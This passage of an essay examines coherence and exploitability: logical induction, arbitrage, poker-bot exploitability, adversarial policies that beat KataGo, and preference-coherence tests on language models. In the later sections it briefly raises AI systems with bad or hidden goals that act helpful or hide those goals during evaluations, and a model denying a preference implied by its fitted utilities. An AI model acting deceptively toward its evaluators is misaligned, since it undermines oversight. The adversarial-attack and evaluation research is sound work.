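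The result covers a very wide range of agents, but only one narrow kind of situation. The trader has to know whether the coin and the ball match, reveal only that, and offer the right swap in both cases. You have to know all this in advance and be unable to commit to refusing the swap. The trader also needs to know how you plan, because someone who takes each offer as it comes would see no reason to pay $1 to be left alone. To exploit that person, the trader has to start them with a black ticket, charge them $5 to swap it for a tails ticket, announce whether the coin and the ball match, and then give them a black ticket and $1 in exchange for the tails ticket. They end with the ticket they started with and $4 less, while someone who plans ahead would refuse the first swap.

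Elga and Gustafsson want to show that disliking ambiguity is irrational, and one possible series of offers may be enough to show that. But their argument gives little reason to expect an AI to lose its dislike of ambiguity, because hardly anyone meets such a series by accident.

### When somebody else chooses the options

Other agents sometimes choose which offers an agent meets. Another commenter on Thornley's essay expected proofs like his to work for agents on their own, or among others who respect their property, but to fail when another agent chooses the options. For example, a sheep can't simply turn down the option of being eaten by a clever wolf.

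An opponent can make a rare situation common. Suppose a company runs a shopping program that buys from thousands of sellers, and one sequence of offers in a billion would make it pay for nothing. If the offers were random, the company might never lose money. But a seller who can test the program cheaply will look for that sequence, and can use it every day until somebody notices. To do this, the seller must learn something about the program's preferences, control several offers in a row, and earn more than the search costs. The same commenter noted that Thornley's policy has a drawback too, because an agent must remember what it has turned down and might have better uses for the memory.

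The wolf example supports a weaker conclusion about coherence. A wolf can eat a sheep with consistent preferences as easily as one with inconsistent preferences, and running faster or having a fence would help the sheep more than consistency does. Coherence protects an agent from opponents who need its consent, such as traders, but it helps against other opponents only if it leads to a better defence.

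### Safety against a limited class of traders

We can specify which opponents an agent should be safe from, instead of requiring safety in every possible situation. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced in 2016, does this for beliefs about mathematics. A perfectly coherent reasoner would be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Real computers can't do this, so they will sometimes hold conflicting beliefs.

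A logical inductor is a program that sets a price between $0 and $1 on mathematical statements every day. A ticket on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so the price works as a probability. Imaginary traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the program if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The program is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it with a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to build one. It simulates more and more of these traders, and each day finds prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.

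Suppose that today the program prices a statement at $0.60 and its opposite at $0.50. A trader can sell one ticket on each for a total of $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, for a sure profit of 10 cents. By the standard of the money pump, this one mistake makes the program incoherent. A logical inductor may make mistakes like this, but it can't keep making them forever, because a very simple trader could then earn money without limit.

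The protection doesn't extend to traders outside the class. Some digits of π are so far along that no fast program can find them. In the long run, a logical inductor will charge about 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if such a digit is a 7, which is sensible for a reasoner that can't work out the digit. A trader with a vastly more powerful computer could buy only the winning tickets and make about 90 cents on each.

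## Markets, natural selection and poker programs as tested examples

Traders in a real market help keep prices coherent, much as imaginary traders do for a logical inductor's prices. If a share costs $50 in London and $51 in New York, people will buy it in London and sell it in New York until the gap is too small to be worth the trouble. Economists call a riskless profit from such a gap arbitrage. When no arbitrage is left, prices are coherent over the assets that people can trade. They can still be much too high or too low, and people may still be missing trades that would benefit them.

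### Prices without arbitrage

In 1985, the economist Lawrence Summers made this point with an imaginary subject called ketchup economics. General economists study what might affect the price of ketchup, such as wages, the cost of tomatoes and buyers' incomes. Ketchup economists distrust such data and study only the prices at which ketchup sells. They find that a two-quart bottle always costs twice as much as a one-quart bottle, apart from small differences due to trading costs, and consider the market's efficiency very well established. Summers was mocking financial economists for comparing asset prices with one another and neglecting what determines their overall level.

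If a one-quart bottle of ketchup costs $3 and a two-quart bottle costs $6, nobody can profit by buying one size and selling the other. The same is true at $30 and $60. The ketchup economists also check that nobody can save money by mixing ketchup from its ingredients. This ties the price of ketchup to the price of tomatoes, but if tomatoes are overpriced, ketchup will be too.

Adding an asset can narrow the range of probabilities that fit market prices, much as adding a plan narrowed the weights that could explain an agent's choice. Suppose a share costs $50 today and will be worth $100, $50 or nothing tomorrow. Ignoring interest, there is no arbitrage if some set of probabilities, all above zero, makes the price of every asset equal to its average payoff. If people can trade only the share, any such probabilities fit as long as $100 and nothing are equally likely. The $50 price is therefore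 consistent with a share that will almost certainly stay at $50 and with one that will almost certainly either double or become worthless.

Suppose people can also trade the right to buy the share for $50 tomorrow. This right is worth $50 if the share rises to $100, and nothing otherwise. If it costs $10, the only probabilities that fit are 20%, 60% and 20%. If it costs $30, no probabilities fit, and someone could sell two of these rights for $60, buy a share with $50 of the money, and keep at least $10 whatever happens. Even when the prices fit a single set of probabilities, those probabilities can be wrong. For example, the share might have only a 5% chance of doubling, rather than 20%.

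A market can also lack an asset that people would like to trade. Suppose an ice cream seller earns $100 on sunny days and $20 on rainy days, an umbrella seller earns the reverse, and sun and rain are equally likely. Both would rather have $60 every day. A contract that pays out when it rains would let them arrange this, but if nobody offers one and the two never meet, both remain exposed to the risk. An economist looking for arbitrage in the prices of ice cream and umbrellas would not detect this missed trade.

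### One mutation at a time

Natural selection has a different set of options, which depends on which mutations occur. tsvibt describes it as a very strong search over single mutations. A mutation that occurs occasionally and makes its carriers significantly fitter will probably soon become the most common variant in the species. Even someone who understood an animal perfectly might therefore find few single mutations that would improve it. There are exceptions, because chance can outweigh a small advantage and the fitness of some variants depends on how common they are.

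Natural selection does much worse if we count every genome that could work. In a giraffe, the nerve that connects the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart, and runs back up. A direct route would be several metres shorter. tsvibt also imagines animals that might be very fit but would never evolve, such as lions with retractable steel claws made from dirt they have swallowed, and humans with built-in silicon calculators.

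Rerouting the nerve probably requires several changes at once. Suppose it took only two, each occurring once in 100 million births and each harmful without the other. If they occur independently, they will appear together once in 10¹⁶ births, which is far more than the number of giraffes that have ever lived. Usually one change will appear alone, and selection will remove it before the other arrives.

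### Poker with a few bet sizes

Poker allows a more precise comparison, because researchers can keep a program's strategy fixed and change only what its opponent may do. The usual test is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each get two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before each hand, one player must bet a set amount called the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Players can then fold (give up the pot), call (match the other player's bet), or raise by almost any number of chips. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in the version with fixed bet sizes.

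The strongest programs of the mid-2010s therefore solved a much smaller game. Their developers grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, such as the size of the pot or all the player's chips ("all-in"). Each program then played this smaller game against itself many times and shifted towards the actions that would have earned more. Its average strategy approached a Nash equilibrium, so no opponent in the smaller game could win much from it in the long run.

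In a real match, the opponent could bet amounts that the small game left out, and the program would treat such a bet as the closest one in the small game. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and the opponent bets 160, which the program treats as 100. In the small game, calling costs 100 chips to win 200, so it makes sense with any hand that has more than a 33% chance of winning. In the real game, calling costs 160 to win 260, so the hand needs more than a 38% chance. With a 35% chance, the program calls because calling gains 5 chips on average in the small game, but in the real game it loses 13 on average.

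Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an opponent could win from poker programs. Poker researchers call a strategy's average loss to the best possible opponent its exploitability, which is different from the sure loss of a money pump. Nobody could compute the best possible opponent for the full game, so Lisý and Bowling built a simpler one called local best response. It can look up how likely the program is to take each action with each hand, and it uses this and the program's bets to work out the probability of each of the 1,326 pairs of cards the program might hold. It then picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. This way of playing is crude but legal, so the best possible opponent must win at least as much.

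A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, because they lose the big blind half the time and half a big blind the rest of the time. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second and third best of 2016. Local best response won between about 3,300 and 5,100 mbb per hand from them, so each would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every time. In the competition, fewer than 24 mbb per hand had separated the top three in their matches against one another. The third-place program also lost less to local best response than the second-place program, which had beaten it in the competition. A tournament between programs with similar weaknesses therefore revealed little about how much a different opponent could win from them.

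Unfamiliar bet sizes caused only a small part of these losses. For two of the programs, the researchers knew which bets the small game contained, and local best response won over 4,700 mbb per hand against them using only those bets. Most of the loss came from grouping hands together, which made the programs play different hands the same way.

To separate the two causes, Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but modeled only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. The program's strategy was the same in every row of this table.

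| Opponent | Actions the opponent may use | Opponent's winnings (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | The program's own four | 90 |
| Local best response | The program's own four | −536 |
| Local best response | Fold, call, the minimum bet, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, all-in | 1,849 |
| Local best response | Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | 2,403 |

The program was close to an equilibrium over its own four actions, and local best response was too crude to win anything from it using only those actions. When local best response could use other bet sizes, the program lost more than three times what it would have lost by folding every hand. A translation method that chose at random between neighbouring bet sizes reduced the loss only to 1,981.

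### When more bet sizes make a strategy worse

The obvious remedy is to add more bet sizes to the small game. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that this can backfire. They used a tiny form of poker called Leduc hold'em, with six cards, two rounds of betting and, in their no-limit version, 12 chips per player. It is small enough for a computer to find the best possible opponent. They solved various simplified versions and measured how much the resulting strategies would lose in the full game, in thousandths of a chip per hand:

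| Player's bets in the simplified game | Opponent's bets in the simplified game | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| All-in | All-in | 238.0 |
| Pot, all-in | All-in | 246.2 |
| Pot, all-in | Pot, all-in | 373.3 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | Half pot, pot, all-in | 185.4 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 94.0 |
| All sizes | All-in | 247.7 |
| All-in | All sizes | 5.7 |

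Giving both players a pot-sized bet made the strategy over 50% more exploitable, even though it brought the simplified game closer to the real one. Adding a few more bet sizes made the strategy much better, so a developer who tested only one extra bet could have wrongly concluded that adding bet sizes doesn't help.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how an extra option can do harm. You can play A or B, and your opponent can play c or d. A earns you 8 against c and nothing against d, while B earns you 5 against c and 6 against d. If the simplified game contains only B and c, you play B and will earn at least 5 in the real game. If we add A to the simplified game, you switch to it because it earns 8. Your opponent in the real game can then play d and leave you with nothing.

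If your opponent really could play only c, adding A would have helped you. It hurt you because it let you exploit a limit that exists only in the model. Giving the opponent extra options can also hurt you, because a strategy that guards against the new bet may do worse against the bets still missing from the model.

Waugh and colleagues prove that extra options for the player are safe if the simplified game places no limits on the opponent. In the last two rows of their results, a player who can make any bet but has prepared only for all-in bets is exploitable for 247.7, compared with 5.7 for a player who can bet only all-in but has prepared for every bet. In this game, avoiding exploitation depends far more on the options a player expects from others than on the options it has itself. But solving a large game with no limits on one of the players usually takes too much computation.

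### Solving the hand again during play

By 2017, the strongest programs avoided much of this problem by solving parts of the game again during the hand, using the bets the players had actually made. Libratus started from a strategy for a simplified game. If the opponent bet an amount that this game didn't include, Libratus added the bet to its model and worked out a new strategy for the rest of the hand. DeepStack recalculated its strategy each time it acted and used a neural network to estimate the value of positions further ahead. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that local best response lost over 350 mbb per hand to it. The paper notes that either DeepStack is much harder to exploit than earlier programs or finding its weaknesses takes an opponent that looks further ahead.

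Libratus beat some of the world's best poker professionals, partly by making bets they seldom used. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it going all-in for a pot of only $100 or $200, which could leave a professional with the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes. Strong human players had settled on a narrow range of bet sizes that served them well against one another, and they had little practice responding to bets outside that range.

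Poker programs have improved since then. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report that their company's program, which also computes its strategy during play, beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands in 2022. Slumbot had won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, with a strategy computed in advance for a simplified game. For comparison, a strong professional wins about 50 mbb per hand against typical opponents. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (September 2026) describe a program that learns during training which bet sizes to use, rather than choosing from a fixed list. After four days of training, it played about as well as Slumbot without recomputing its strategy during the hand. Local best response lost about 1,620 mbb per hand to it, although a better opponent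 might still win.

General language models are weaker at poker but catching up. The best model that Provost and colleagues tested lost 160 mbb per hand to their program, while GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, had lost 1,362. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that a language model given written poker rules, but no special training or solver, performed within the range of programs that use solvers.

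Even a small loss to the company's program wouldn't show that a model is hard to exploit, because the program doesn't adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues compare this with rock, paper, scissors, where a player who always picks rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random but loses every time to one who notices the pattern. Their best model had a similar habit. It answered an opening raise with another raise only when it held very strong cards, so an opponent who noticed could fold. The benchmark measures performance against one nearly unexploitable opponent, and a less careful opponent who studied the model might win more from it.

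### Beating Go programs with legal moves

The poker programs were exploitable partly because they had prepared for only some of the bets an opponent could make. Go programs have also been exploited, although the strongest can represent every legal move on the game's 361-point board and have practised against themselves in millions of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in over 97% of games. KataGo was searching deeply enough to play far better than any human. The attacking programs could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

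Each program that beat KataGo was an adversary, meaning a program trained to beat one particular opponent. Most amateurs can beat these adversaries, which didn't win by playing Go well. Wang and colleagues had the adversary play a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learn only from its own moves. It could check what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but could not see inside the network. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

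In the most effective attack, the adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to save its stones, and many moves after the loss has become unavoidable, it still rates its position as winning. Human experts have learned the attack and can use it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

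The moves that would have saved the ring were therefore among KataGo's options, since they were legal and it could represent them, but it misjudged the danger. More search helped only partly, and the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Good average performance doesn't prevent this kind of failure. KataGo had trained mainly against copies of itself, which rarely set this trap and misjudged the same danger.

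Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first used versions of KataGo that its developer had trained on positions from the ring attack. These versions never lost to the original adversary, but after retraining with only 8% of the computing power used for the defence, the adversary won up to 92% of games. Another new adversary found a trick without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

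The second defence, an arms race, made attacks harder but did not stop them. Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but one last round of training produced an adversary that won 90% of games against it. That adversary still won 42% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched little but only 4% when it searched more.

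The third defence tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at the level of top human professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games.

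In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and got a more hopeful result. In games that started from 24 positions containing rings, an existing adversary beat an ordinary network 70% of the time and the combined network 24% of the time. However, nobody had trained this adversary against the combined network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed adversary is easy, but that each of their defences failed once they trained a new adversary. To find out whether the combined network is safer, someone would have to train an adversary to beat it.

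## What coherence tests on language models can and cannot show

The Go program KataGo looked almost unbeatable until researchers trained opponents to find its weaknesses. Tests of whether language models have coherent preferences have a similar limitation, because they can reveal contradictions only in answers to the questions researchers ask. Most of these tests ask a model to choose from a small menu, although it normally produces text one short piece at a time. A good result could mean that the model's preferences are consistent, or that the menus gave it little chance to be inconsistent.

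### How much a test can reveal

Suppose we ask a model to choose between each pair of three cities. There are eight possible sets of answers, and only two form a cycle, so a model that answered at random would look consistent 75% of the time. If we also ask it to choose from all three cities at once, there are 24 possible sets of answers, and only six fit a ranking. The random model would then look consistent 25% of the time.

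Testing more options also makes it harder to pass by luck. This table shows how often random answers would fit a ranking if we asked about every pair:

| Options | Pairs | Chance that random answers fit a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million |

Economists call a test's ability to detect inconsistent choosers its power. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of a shopping experiment by simulating shoppers who spend their money at random and counting how many fail the test. Some experiments have no power. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on bread and cheese, and later spends $20 on them at the same prices. The two choices can't conflict, because the shopper couldn't have afforded the $20 basket the first time.

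A shopper who follows a simple rule can pass even a test that nearly all random shoppers fail. For example, someone who always spends everything on bread will pass, and so will someone who always spends half the money on each good.

The menu also limits how much we can learn from each choice about what a model prefers. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a pair and about 3.5 bits for 11 options. There are more than 10¹¹³⁴ ways to rank 500 outcomes, so identifying one ranking can take 3,768 or more choices between pairs. Measuring how much more the model values one outcome than another would take further choices.

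### Dividing a budget

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example of a shopper who fails. If the goods are fruit, the shopper buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, and two apples and one pear when the prices are swapped. The shopper pays $5 each time, when the other basket would have cost $4. A trader who sells the shopper the $5 basket and buys the $4 one on both days ends up with no fruit and a $2 profit.

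Economists often score such choices with Sydney Afriat's index. We count a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and the score is the largest e at which no conflict remains. This shopper scores 0.8, because the rejected baskets cost four fifths as much as the chosen ones. Apart from some exact ties, a score of 1 means some utility function explains all the choices.

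Lanier and colleagues prove that, if the value of an extra dollar stays constant, the most a trader could extract in this way equals the smallest waste that any well-behaved utility function would imply. The shopper's real utility function may imply far more waste.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a budget experiment on GPT-3.5. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each version 100 times, and gave the same tasks to people. These are the average scores:

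| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices worded differently | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The test had plenty of power against random choice, since 99.9% of simulated random shoppers failed it. But GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers gave prices as points per unit of a good instead of units per point, although it could buy the same baskets. It also did worse when it had to pick from a list. People's scores fell too, but by less. The near-perfect result therefore covers 25 budgets for two goods, with prices worded in one way.

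With only two goods, any cycle of preferences that shows up in the choices includes two that directly contradict each other. So an experiment like this can't detect a passenger who prefers city A to B, B to C, and C to A, but never reverses any of those preferences.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the preferences that would explain the model's choices. In all four versions, the weight on one of the two goods was between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a number for how easily one good replaces the other was between 0.46 and 0.52. If both were exactly 0.5 and one good cost three times as much as the other, the model would spend 75 points on the cheaper good and 25 on the other, whatever the goods were. This looks more like one rule for dividing points than separate preferences about risk, strangers and tomatoes.

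More budgets make a perfect result harder to achieve. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports that only 20 of 154 people (13%) made choices that fit a utility function exactly across 50 budgets. A language model can answer thousands of such questions cheaply, so Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes much larger tests that include the same problem in different words. If a model passes one of his tests, no further analysis of the same answers could show that it was irrational in the sense tested. But many utility functions could explain those answers, and some could be terrible.

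Andrews applies the same approach to probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 50% for Boston and 40% for New York. Those two numbers alone cannot conflict. But if the model also puts the chance of rain in at least one of the cities at 95%, a trader can use tickets that pay $1 if the forecast event happens, buying one on each city for a total of 90 cents and selling one on "at least one" for 95 cents. The trader gains at least 5 cents whatever the weather. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues, who checked logically related forecasts and found substantial conflicts even in models that reason at length before answering. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate.

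### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, requiring "A" or "B" as the reply. They asked about each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and chose the next pairs by how much they expected to learn from them.

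They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation with variance σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time.

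This function fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. These results are much stronger evidence of coherence than the budget experiment, but they cover only pairs of short descriptions that the researchers wrote.

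Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. These questions are closer to how people use AI, because the model has to think of the options itself. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the fitted utilities don't explain the other answers, which make up just under 40%.

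The method can also make some inconsistencies look like uncertainty. A model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time once the researchers combined its answers from both orderings of the options, so it would seem indifferent between all 500. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly, and the fitted utilities don't explain that denial.

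Andrews considers the strength of the finding contested, because a 2026 study by Ajayi and colleagues put models under more pressure and found substantial incoherence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that language models can look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes tests of all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The score for transitivity is the share of sets of three options in which a model's choices don't go in a circle, so a model that answered at random would score about 75%. For continuity and independence, the researchers told the models to maximise money. Those two tests therefore measure how well a model follows a stated goal when choosing between lotteries, and give little evidence about any preferences of its own. Andrews summarises the results as widespread violations,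 with substantial improvement in models that reason for longer.

Results on moral choices are more mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports on five models that each made choices in 12 sets of short stories, which varied in the seriousness of the stakes and the order of the options. A single ranking of moral principles could explain the choices in 36 of the 60 sets. The model also stuck to its ranking firmly in only 8 sets, with at least a 90% chance of making the same choice each time. No model's choices could be explained this way in all 12 of its sets, so a ranking that explained them at one level of seriousness might not explain them at another.

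Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested whether the other options on a menu affect a model's choice. They asked twelve models to pick from a list of investments, each with its expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. If a model's weights were public, the researchers could read its score for each letter directly. They asked the other models many times.

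Transitivity was close to perfect, but how much the model seemed to value an investment could change if it was moved to a different place on the list, or if a third investment was added that was clearly worse than one already there. Suppose a model picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. If we add a bad investment C and the model picks it 10% of the time, the standard theory predicts 54% for A and 36% for B, which keeps the odds at 3 to 2. A result of 50% and 40% would leave A in front but by less. When A and B start out nearly equal, a shift like this can reverse the choice. Buchanan and Foster found that the ranking was fairly stable but its strength was not, so a test that used only clearly different investments would miss most of the problem.

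The researchers also trained one model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices closely matched the target. Consistent choices from such menus can therefore come directly from training on those choices, without any wider goal.

### Using the abilities a model has

A model could have perfectly consistent preferences and still put little effort into satisfying them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

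goal-directedness = (model's result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair totals 15 cm on average, and the tallest pair totals 17 cm on average.

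The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, to find out what it could do. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If this agent averages 16.8 cm and the model averages 15.9 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it uses its measurements as well as possible.

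Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. None was fully goal-directed on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

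This measures inefficiency relative to an explicit set of results, those that an agent with the model's measured abilities could get. It has two weaknesses. If a model is also careless when it only has to measure a block, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high. A model may also care about things besides height. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that values both height and brevity might be right to stop measuring early.

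A high score also would not show what other goals the model has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good goals as AI systems become more capable, because a system with bad goals could have reasons to be helpful.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

In February 2026, researchers in a fellowship program at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a study of how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that makes mistakes tends to make the same mistake every time. They asked each question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

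error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 12, and another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model is right on average, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this split that applies to probabilities.

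The tests, run in the summer of 2025, covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about attitudes that could make an AI dangerous. In all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. One critic suggested that this could come from the questions, if a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one, and the comparison doesn't rule that out. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them, which also suggests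 that length itself isn't the cause.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as model size increased. On the hardest questions, they became less consistent or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy.

The clearest effect of size came from an artificial task, in which the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

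Averaging several attempts also reduced error-incoherence. For example, if bias² is 1 and variance is 4, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 50%. This works for exam questions, but an AI that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with three others.

The idea for the study came from a 2023 survey by one of its authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. One group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A critic of the survey argued that its questions mixed wanting one specific thing with having parts that work well together. If wanting one thing makes an entity coherent, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. But a thermostat has only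 two actions, so it has few opportunities to pursue conflicting aims. The survey shows how people apply the word "coherent" to entities with enormously different sets of options.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the study hadn't measured coherence in the usual sense. On its measure, error-incoherence, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. A model that answers 9.9 or 10.1 when the right answer is 10 scores 1, although it is almost always nearly right. The measure could also penalise good poker, because a player who bluffs at random acts differently in identical situations.

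For example, a taxi passenger who makes the same losing round trip every time is perfectly consistent across attempts, but a trader can exploit them on every one.

One of the authors accepted much of this criticism. He wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that other kinds of coherence matter, such as how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within one attempt are related. He also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error-incoherence" in the revised paper and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

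The results could still bear on the prediction about advanced AI. One commenter argued that if AI systems become very good at pursuing goals before they acquire the right ones, their failures should be consistent, because a capable agent with a wrong goal will usually see the best way to pursue it. Mostly inconsistent failures would then be weak evidence against that scenario. Another author added that developers work hard to reduce total error but don't particularly try to change how it divides into bias and variance. He thinks trends in that division are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments are.

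This evidence seems weak for a reason the paper partly acknowledges. Measuring bias and variance requires a known target, so the tasks had correct answers, programs to run or a lowest point to reach. For exam questions, the option space was only a few listed answers. For programming problems, models could write any code, but the researchers recorded only which automatic checks it passed. An AI pursuing a hidden goal would show up as biased if the goal affected its answers to these questions, but if it had no reason to act on the goal during an exam, its mistakes could be as random as any other model's.

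The paper also argues that optimisers make up a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect AI to become one without considerable effort. Critics pointed out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and developers have built many of those. The argument shows that effort is needed, but developers are already making that effort.

### Comparing a policy with chance

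Since some utility function fits every policy, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look instead at how much more likely a policy is if somebody chose it to earn rewards:

G(policy) is the chance of getting the policy by drawing random rewards and solving for a good policy, divided by the chance of getting it by drawing a policy at random.

Suppose a robot is in a building with two rooms, a kitchen and a hall. In each room it can stay or move to the other, so it has four policies, and a random draw gives each a 25% chance. Each room has a random reward, and the robot cares about its average reward in the long run. If the kitchen has the higher reward, the best policy is to stay in the kitchen and leave the hall. If the hall has the higher reward, the best policy is the reverse. Each of these two policies has a 50% chance of being best, twice its chance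 of being drawn, so each scores 2. Always staying and always moving both score 0, because neither is best unless the rewards are exactly equal.

If we instead attach a separate random reward to each of the four actions, always moving is best whenever the two moves have a higher average reward than staying in either room. This happens about 29% of the time, so changing only the description of what the robot might care about raises the score for always moving from 0 to about 1.2.

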